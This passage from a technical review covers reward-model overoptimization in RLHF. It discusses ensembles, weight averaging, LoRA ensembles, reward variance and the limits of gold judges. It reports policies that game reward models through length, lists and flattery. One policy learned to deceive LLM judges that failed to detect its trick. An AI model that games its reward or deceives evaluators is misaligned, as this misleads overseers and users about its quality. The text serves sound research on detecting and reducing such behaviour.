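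Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to these methods prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold reward.

The plain mean probably did worse because the policy could still exploit individual members. When a policy trained on the mean, the variance of the members' scores for its responses almost tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With a variance penalty, it rose by only about 20% with noisy labels.

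Ensembling improved results on top of the gains from a larger reward model or more data. Even with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, which were almost as large as the policy, using the minimum or the penalized mean of the ensemble's scores beat using a single model. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

Ensembles may handle random label flips better than other kinds of noise. The members all trained on the same wrong labels, but no simple rule predicts which labels are wrong, so each member probably fits them differently. A systematic mistake, such as favouring longer answers, does follow a simple rule, so every member can learn it.

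### Why different pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues worked mostly with human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

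On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models disagreed about the responses that optimization selected. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.2 points above an average summary. Other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model scored that choice 2.0 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.7 points above. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two with different pretraining.

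Eisenstein and colleagues call reward models underspecified because the training data and procedure leave open which of several reward functions a network will learn, and ordinary test data can't distinguish them. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained features, so models with the same pretraining tend to misjudge the same responses. Models with different pretraining share fewer errors, and averaging can remove the errors they don't share.

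The win rates below are for the best of 64 summaries, chosen by the mean score, against summaries from the starting policy. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences, was the judge:

| Reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

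An ensemble of five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each did about as well as a single model with 3 billion. But five models with 220 million each did much worse than a single model with 770 million, even though they had more parameters in total.

Separately pretrained ensembles also did better on summaries when the judge was a PaLM 2 language model that had not been trained on these preferences. On a dialogue task with the same judge, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat single models.

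In these tests the plain mean was usually the best formula or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. The cautious formulas did slightly better only with the smallest models on summaries. This fits Coste and colleagues' results if cautious formulas mainly correct large individual errors, since Coste and colleagues used mostly small proxies and often a quarter of their labels were wrong.

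Ensembles did not prevent overoptimization under reinforcement learning. With 220-million-parameter reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the judge's average score for summaries from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with an ensemble of separately pretrained ones. With ensembles of the larger reward models, the T5 judge's scores showed no such decline, but the PaLM 2 judge detected more reward hacking.

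### Reward hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for differences between the optimized policies' answers and the training data. Using 770-million-parameter reward models, they found several reward hacks that even ensembles of separately pretrained models did not prevent.

In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists, so comparing the two groups beforehand would not have revealed a bias toward lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members.

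With the ensemble, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and optimization greatly exaggerated both tendencies. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers, which left less in them that could be wrong. Ensembles gave only small improvements on this task, probably because the same simple strategy could score well under every reward model.

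The members' scores did not differ enough to flag these responses. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the length example, if every member learned the straight line, the mean and the minimum would both equal that line, and the variance would be zero.

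### How many models an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this limit using the correlation between the members' errors. Suppose each of J members has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The 1/J term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the other approaches ρσ². Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the effective size of the ensemble, which is the number of models with independent errors that would do equally well:

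effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

If the models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that equivalent above 2. Averaging two models with a correlation of 0.2 gives the same reduction as those five. Making the members less alike can therefore help more than adding members, which fits the advantage of separate pretraining.

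Optimization makes the remaining error matter more. Let v be the variance of the mean's error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the best-scoring of K responses is at most

√(2v log K)

leaving aside any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. With σ² = 1 and K = 1,000, this bound is 3.7 for a single model. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 lower it to 2.9, and infinitely many would lower it only to 2.6. By this measure, choosing among 1,000 responses with the five models is as safe as choosing among about 63 with one. The calculation doesn't cover rare, enormous errors, because variance and correlation alone say little about the tails.

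### Why agreement does not show that the scores are right

The variance of the members' scores measures only the errors on which they differ. If the members are equally accurate and share the same zero point, its expected value is

disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The expected disagreement among ensemble members and the variance of their mean's error always add up to σ², the variance of each member's error. With five members and σ² = 1, raising the correlation between members' errors from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the disagreement from 0.4 to 0.08 and raises the variance of the mean's error from 0.6 to 0.92. Higher correlation therefore makes the ensemble look more certain while making its average less reliable.

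No other calculation on the scores can reveal the shared error. Suppose all five members give an answer a score of 8. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and every member may overrate it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. To distinguish the two cases, a developer needs outside evidence, such as human ratings or a test of whether the answer is correct, or a further assumption about the errors.

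Disagreement between reward models is also less useful for choosing which comparisons people should label when it is only weakly linked to error. Gleave and Irving (2022) found that choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. They suspected that their reward models were too similar because all came from one pretrained language model.

An imperfect outside judge can make an ensemble seem worse than it is. If researchers estimate each member's error by subtracting the judge's score from the member's score, the judge's mistake enters every estimate and looks like a shared error. Suppose five reward models have independent errors with variance 1, and the judge's errors also have variance 1. The estimated correlation is then 0.5, so the ensemble appears equivalent to 1.67 independent models instead of 5. Using two judges with independent errors would remove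 this distortion, but two language models used as judges may well make the same mistakes.

### Audits of real ensembles

Afrin and Shihab tested combinations of existing reward models from the DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral families, using a reward model from the Llama family as the judge. An ensemble of four had an effective size of about 1.5. The judge's own errors may have lowered this estimate, but Kohli (2026) similarly found that nine language models from seven families, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

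The ensemble of four reduced overrating more than it improved the choice of response. Each row below compares one DeBERTa model with the ensemble when choosing among 32 responses from one language model. The missed quality is the gap between the chosen response and the best available one, according to the judge:

| Source of responses | Overrating, single model | Overrating, ensemble | Missed quality, single model | Missed quality, ensemble |
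|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The ensemble reduced overrating by 33% and 46%, but it reduced missed quality by only 10% and 16%. A developer who looked only at the drop in overrating would overestimate how much the policy had improved.

A second audit used school math problems with known answers, so it did not rely on an imperfect judge. For each problem, five reward models chose among 32 answers from a small language model that was right 3% of the time. Averaging the five models' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The averaged scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer available. Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement and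 weighting the models by their error correlations each reached about 11%, which was not reliably better than the plain mean.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the weights of several reward models into a single network the same size as one of them. This works when the reward models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because their weights stay close enough together. It doesn't work for networks trained from scratch, even if they have the same starting weights. When two fine-tuned reward models were merged this way, the resulting model's accuracy was at least the mean of the two models' accuracies.

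The models also have to differ, or averaging would achieve nothing. The researchers varied the data order, learning rate and dropout, and started the models from different checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run.

Weight averaging suppresses rare features more strongly than score averaging does. Suppose each training run learns a certain feature with probability p. In a simplified two-layer classifier, averaging the scores of many runs multiplies the feature's contribution by p. Averaging the weights multiplies it by p², because one layer extracts the feature and the next uses it, and averaging dilutes both. A feature that every run learns keeps its full contribution under either method, while one that a fifth of the runs learn keeps 0.2 of it under score averaging and 0.04 under weight averaging.

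Weight averaging should reduce the effect of mislabelled examples if each training run memorizes them differently. Ramé and colleagues tested this by swapping 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than a score ensemble and was slightly more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies.

On the task of summarizing Reddit posts, a policy trained on a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model. The language model that labelled the training data also judged the comparisons, so the result shows closer agreement with that model and would not reveal biases in its labels.

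Averaging the weights of more reward models delayed the collapse in quality, as measured by a larger reward model. But peak quality was no higher with ten models than with six, possibly because the last four were individually less accurate. The best KL coefficient was lower than for a single reward model, so the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell. Weight averaging also beat score averaging when both used two models. The researchers didn't run larger score ensembles because of the compute required, so the advantage of six weight-averaged models over a score ensemble of two comes partly from using more models.

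### Low-rank ensembles

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory each ensemble member needs. It keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to them, written as the product of two thin matrices. All members can then share one large network and store only their own corrections.

The drawback of LoRA ensembles is that their members tend to be too alike. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a training term that pushes the members' corrections in different directions. Its ensembles had five members and trained only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On a dialogue dataset, accuracy was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one.

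Diversity also made disagreement more informative. In the ordinary ensemble, disagreement rose quickly during the first 50 nats of optimization, which made good responses hard to distinguish from the overoptimized ones that came later. In the diverse ensemble, it rose gradually throughout. A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still clearly overoptimized, but subtracting a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from the mean eliminated the overoptimization in the summarization experiment. Zhai and colleagues warn that this penalty can also discourage good but unusual responses.

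The benefit of such a penalty isn't consistent across studies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward did about as well as using the mean alone. They used ensembles of three reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and compared LoRA members with members that shared the whole network except the score head. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, policies trained with LoRA members scored 4.35, and those trained with shared-network members scored 4.20. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the difference could be due to chance. The LoRA members worked well only after the researchers had fully fine-tuned the shared network on part of the preference data.

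### Splitting one model and merging it again

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates diversity inside a single reward model. It makes eight copies, called experts, of some of the network's layers. One expert processes every word, and a small router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each word. After training on preferences, the method averages the experts' weights to produce a network of the original size. It gives the always-active expert a fixed share of 75% and sets the other shares using 1,000 comparisons.

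The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four takes about four times as long. Training takes about twice as long as for one ordinary model, compared with four times for the ensemble. GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies trained with each kind of reward model, all based on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. With six routed experts active during training, the merged model's results were:

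| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

With four active experts, the merged model lost to the ensemble mean more often than it won (17.1% to 11.8%). Its comparison with an ordinary reward model is also less impressive because the ordinary model was weak. In a separate test on helpful dialogue, the ordinary model picked the preferred response only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

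Merging reduced overoptimization, but the gold reward still declined after its peak. It ended well above the level reached with the ordinary reward model. The outcome depended on the always-active expert's share. A share of 75% gave the highest peak, and 50% gave the best final result. With 10%, the gold reward fell late in training while the proxy reward rose substantially.

### Which shortcuts averaging might keep

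Averaging seems to remove errors that vary from one training run to the next and keep those that recur in every run. This is an inference, but the reward hacks that survived in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles support it. If it is right, averaging shares a weakness with other kinds of regularization, in that it will often keep features that are easy to learn, including shortcuts such as length.

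Weight averaging could increase a reward model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose every run learns to reward length, but only 60% of runs learn to reward sound arguments. In the simplified classifier, averaging the scores multiplies the influence of soundness relative to length by 0.6, while averaging the weights multiplies it by 0.36. Ramé and colleagues expect the opposite, by analogy with research on features that stay predictive across different environments. But their runs all used the same preference data, so a shortcut that predicts those labels would do so equally well in every run.

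Ensemble members with different pretraining or different preference data should share fewer errors. Weight averaging requires a common pretrained model, so it can't use different pretraining, but a score ensemble can. A score ensemble could also average the scores of reward models that penalize length with those of models that favour it, which might cancel some of the bias. But averaging would not remove a bias that every member shares, such as the preference for unhedged wrong answers that Fein and colleagues found in all five models they tested.

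## What accuracy tests and stand-in judges can show

Claims about the robustness of reward models rest mostly on two measurements. One is accuracy, the share of response pairs in a fixed test set that a reward model ranks correctly. The other is how a stand-in judge, usually a large reward model or a language model, rates the policy that optimization produces. Tien and colleagues' robots failed despite reward models with high accuracy, and Lamparth and colleagues proved that fixed tests cannot reliably show whether a correction removes a bias or moves it elsewhere. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two responses' scores are, which matters a great deal in reinforcement learning.

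### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores across the responses a policy gives to one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the scores are. If V is the average reward variance under the starting policy, then raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes

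time ≥ constant / V^(1/3)

The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold.

Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, raise or lower a response's probability according to how far its score is above or below average. If all the likely responses score almost the same, these changes are close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that they also can't quickly become large again.

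In an invented example, a policy has three equally likely responses and can adjust the probability of each one separately:

| True value | Flat reward | Steep reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

The flat reward ranks every pair correctly, while the steep one swaps the two worst responses. But the steep reward raises the average true value 25 times as fast at the start of training. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them, so it does better with the flat reward.

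Multiplying the flat scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Rescaling works less well when a reward gives similar scores to the responses the policy usually writes and widely different scores to rare ones, because it also widens the gaps between the rare ones. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy, since a reward can be flat for one policy and steep for another.

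They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and ArmoRM as the gold model. Five learned reward models differed in how many of their training prompts came with the policy's own responses instead of responses from an existing dataset. A sixth reward kept the gold model's rankings but compressed its gaps. All the scores were on a common scale:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
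|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold rankings, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Over six passes through the prompts, the perfectly accurate but flat reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes, a learned proxy worked better than the gold model. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The second correlation is negative largely because the experimenters had built one of the rewards to be both accurate and flat. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a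 correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. When policies were trained against a learned proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner than when they were trained against the gold model, and it could eventually fall. Policies trained on the accurate rewards also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

Comparing reward models after a fixed number of steps therefore confuses how fast the policy changes with how good the reward model is. A regularizer that narrows the gaps between scores may look harmful after a short run because the policy has barely improved, or safe after a long one because the policy has barely moved. Neither result is much evidence of which responses the reward model favours.

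### Errors that speed up training

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, but some wrong rankings help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) describe a policy with one excellent response worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8, and many bad ones worth −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the excellent one, training on the true values first moves nearly all the probability onto the mediocre response. Progress stalls there because the gradient almost vanishes when one response is nearly certain. If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the excellent one. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

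A coarser reward can help for the same reason. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy to satisfy two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy could end up satisfying only that one under the half-point reward, but it learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In other cases with one easy and one hard constraint, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. So discarding information from a reward can improve training even without noisy labels, but the effect depends on what the policy can already do.

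Shang and colleagues used the theory to design a new accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

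### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, they saved each reward model at different points in its training. The factuality model's accuracy, for example, ranged from 64% after 2 steps to 77% after more than 1,000. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

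This is in effect a test of early stopping, one of the oldest regularizers, and the result favours it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted. That is hard to reconcile with those models scoring highest on test data, since overfitting in the usual sense lowers test accuracy.

Reward variance explains the result on relevance and completeness, but not on factuality. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less variable scores on factuality.

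A bigger problem is that the judges were barely more accurate than the best proxies. Chen and colleagues scored the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, compared with 69%, 77% and 70% for the best proxies. When a policy scores well on the proxy but poorly on the judge, the error may therefore be in either one. The experiment also stopped a run once its KL divergence passed a threshold, so some reward models may have had less training time than others.

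Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in a more controlled comparison. Their reward models check a response against a list of criteria. Each one is a frozen Qwen3 language model with a trained linear classifier on top, so training can't change the pretrained features. GPT-4o supplied the training labels and judged the final policies. All the runs started from the same 4-billion-parameter policy, which scored 0.232 before training:

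| Size of the frozen model | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Agreement (measured by macro-F1, which gives satisfied and unsatisfied criteria equal weight) rises with size throughout, but the policy's score peaks at 1.7 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger models scored so many of the policy's responses near the maximum that little variation remained to learn from. Their training algorithm, GRPO, normally rescales the scores for each prompt to the same spread, so the harm from near-maximum scores might come from this rescaling magnifying meaningless differences rather than from slower training.

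This is the clearest evidence against the rule that larger reward models train better policies, though it covers only one family of policies and one set of science questions. In a blind comparison, people preferred the best policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases. This suggests that training helped, but it doesn't confirm the ranking of the four sizes.

### Predicting best-of-n and reinforcement learning

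Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's only errors were independent, normally distributed noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out the relationship for this case, when quality is also normally distributed. If s is the share of the proxy gain that is real, their formula is equivalent to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

An accuracy of 75% then means that half of the proxy gain is real, and 85% means that about 79% is.

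Real reward models did not follow this curve closely. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each then served as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy's rank correlation with policy performance was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. As n grew, the gold reward hardly fell for any proxy under one gold model but fell for nearly all of them under another, including proxies with similar accuracy. The reward models differed mainly in label noise, the kind of error that regularization should reduce, so this was a favorable test of accuracy as a predictor.

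Better test sets help somewhat. When Wen and colleagues ranked five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation rose from about 0.64 to 0.68 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.69 for reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* compares a much wider range of reward models and finds a larger difference between the two methods. Each question has one good answer and three bad ones, and most of the prompts had not appeared in any earlier test. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the best of 16 responses. The researchers also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on other tasks. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about 60.

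Some of the highest-scoring reward models did far worse than that. They had started from a different version of the language model than the policy had, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model. This also complicates tests of regularization, because a method that keeps a reward model close to its pretrained state could help simply by keeping it similar to the policy.

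Other benchmarks also predict the results of reinforcement learning poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, have rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, and the two benchmarks compared with it do worse. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that optimization can find meaningless text that the top-ranked reward model on *RewardBench 2* scores above good answers.

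### What a gold model misses

Scoring an optimized policy with a gold model avoids the weaknesses of fixed test sets, but the gold model is also a learned network and may share quirks from pretraining with the proxies. Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels according to their gold model's confidence, which would have been closer to human disagreement than labels without random mistakes, but the results were noisier.

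A gold model also can't reveal mistakes in human judgement. Suppose people overrate flattery and the gold model learns to do the same. A proxy that rewards flattery would then count as accurate, and a regularizer that removed this reward would count as harmful.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the gold score rose while the answers got worse. They used a 120-billion-parameter language model as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. Training policies against judges that scored responses without first reasoning produced the familiar rise and fall in gold reward. Larger judges of this kind delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy was severely overoptimized by the end. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

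With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept climbing, which made the problem seem solved, but one of the strongest policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of answering well. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its responses, and all of them used the same strategy. The gold judge still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. The trick also worked on a different language model, the judge for a public benchmark, which ranked this 8-billion-parameter policy above several far stronger models.

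Agreement with the gold judge on fixed tests did not predict how policies would score after training. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the policy trained against the larger judge ended with a very low gold score and the policy trained against the smaller one with a very high score. Reasoning judges produced high gold scores only after learning from the gold judge's written reasoning. Without that step, their policies showed the usual decline. A plausible explanation is that the small judge copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy trained to exploit the small judge could also exploit the gold judge.

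### Split data, other judges and people

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a check that needs no gold model. The researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimized policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores diverged at higher rewards, which the researchers took as a sign that policies exploit a reward model more easily there.

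This design detects errors that depend on which half of the data a reward model was trained on. It misses errors that models learn from either half, such as a preference for length, and the researchers warn that the two models may fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles give an idea of how much a related judge can miss. When one reward model chose summaries, it would have appeared to overrate them by 0.2 points compared with a judge that had the same pretraining, and by 0.5 points compared with a judge that had different pretraining.

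The blind spot makes simple rewards look better than they are. Regularization can reduce errors that differ between the two halves of the data while adding errors that both share. If both reward models use the same regularizer, a split-data test will show the reduction but not the added errors. Training the second model without the regularizer, or from a different pretrained model, would lessen this problem.

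Human evaluation avoids shared pretraining. The 2022 paper describes having crowdworkers compare policies saved at different points in training as the more rigorous test, but notes that it is slow and expensive. People also noticed the deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment, while two strong language models did not. However, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the reward model also learned from human approval, so training and evaluation can fail together. For example, if hurried labelers favour confident answers, hurried evaluators will too. Tests on problems with checkable answers don't have this weakness, but they cover only part of what people want from a language model.

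### Two decisions by developers

DeepSeek avoided using a neural reward model when it trained R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 reasoning model, in 2025. It instead used fixed rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek said that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining one takes extra resources and complicates the process. For R1 itself, it did use neural reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, because no such rules exist for those qualities.

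This is evidence that DeepSeek, a leading developer, did not trust learned rewards under heavy optimization. It is weak evidence for simplicity, because a rule that checks the answer is both simpler and more accurate than a learned score. DeepSeek's explanation also doesn't compare neural reward models with different amounts of regularization.

Both the reward and the pre-launch tests failed to prevent flattery in an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the main reward signal had limited flattery until users' ratings weakened it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update. The test users who liked the new version were poor judges of this fault because the ratings had also rewarded users' approval.

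The update is not clear evidence against simplicity, although one could describe it as a crude reward overpowering a richer one. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and thought the changes might have caused the problem in combination. The case also doesn't show what a simpler or more complex version of either reward would have done.

### An experiment that could settle the question

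A direct test would start every reward model from the same pretrained network and train it on the same comparisons, changing only the strength of one regularizer, from zero to clearly excessive. It would need several random seeds at each strength, because chance can change which shortcut a network learns. Half of the runs would use clean labels and half noisy ones, to separate the regularizer's protection against label noise from its other effects.

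The comparison would have to apply the same amount of optimization to each reward model. For best-of-n, this means using the same n. For reinforcement learning, it means tuning the KL coefficient for each reward model, training past the peak in gold reward, and comparing gold rewards at equal KL divergence, so that flat or small scores aren't mistaken for robustness. Yang and colleagues' best-of-n test of GRM met most of these conditions, but its gold model was closely related to some of the proxies.

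The judges should have as little as possible in common with the proxies or with one another. They could include a reward model with different pretraining and different preference data, a set of problems with checkable answers, and people who have more time than the original labelers and don't know which policy wrote which response. The experimenters should not use any of these judges to choose the regularizer's strength or the stopping point. If an improvement appears only under the judge most similar to the proxies, the regularizer has probably preserved errors they share. The experimenters could also pick one strength by accuracy alone and see how close it comes to the best one, to test whether developers without a gold reward could find a good setting.
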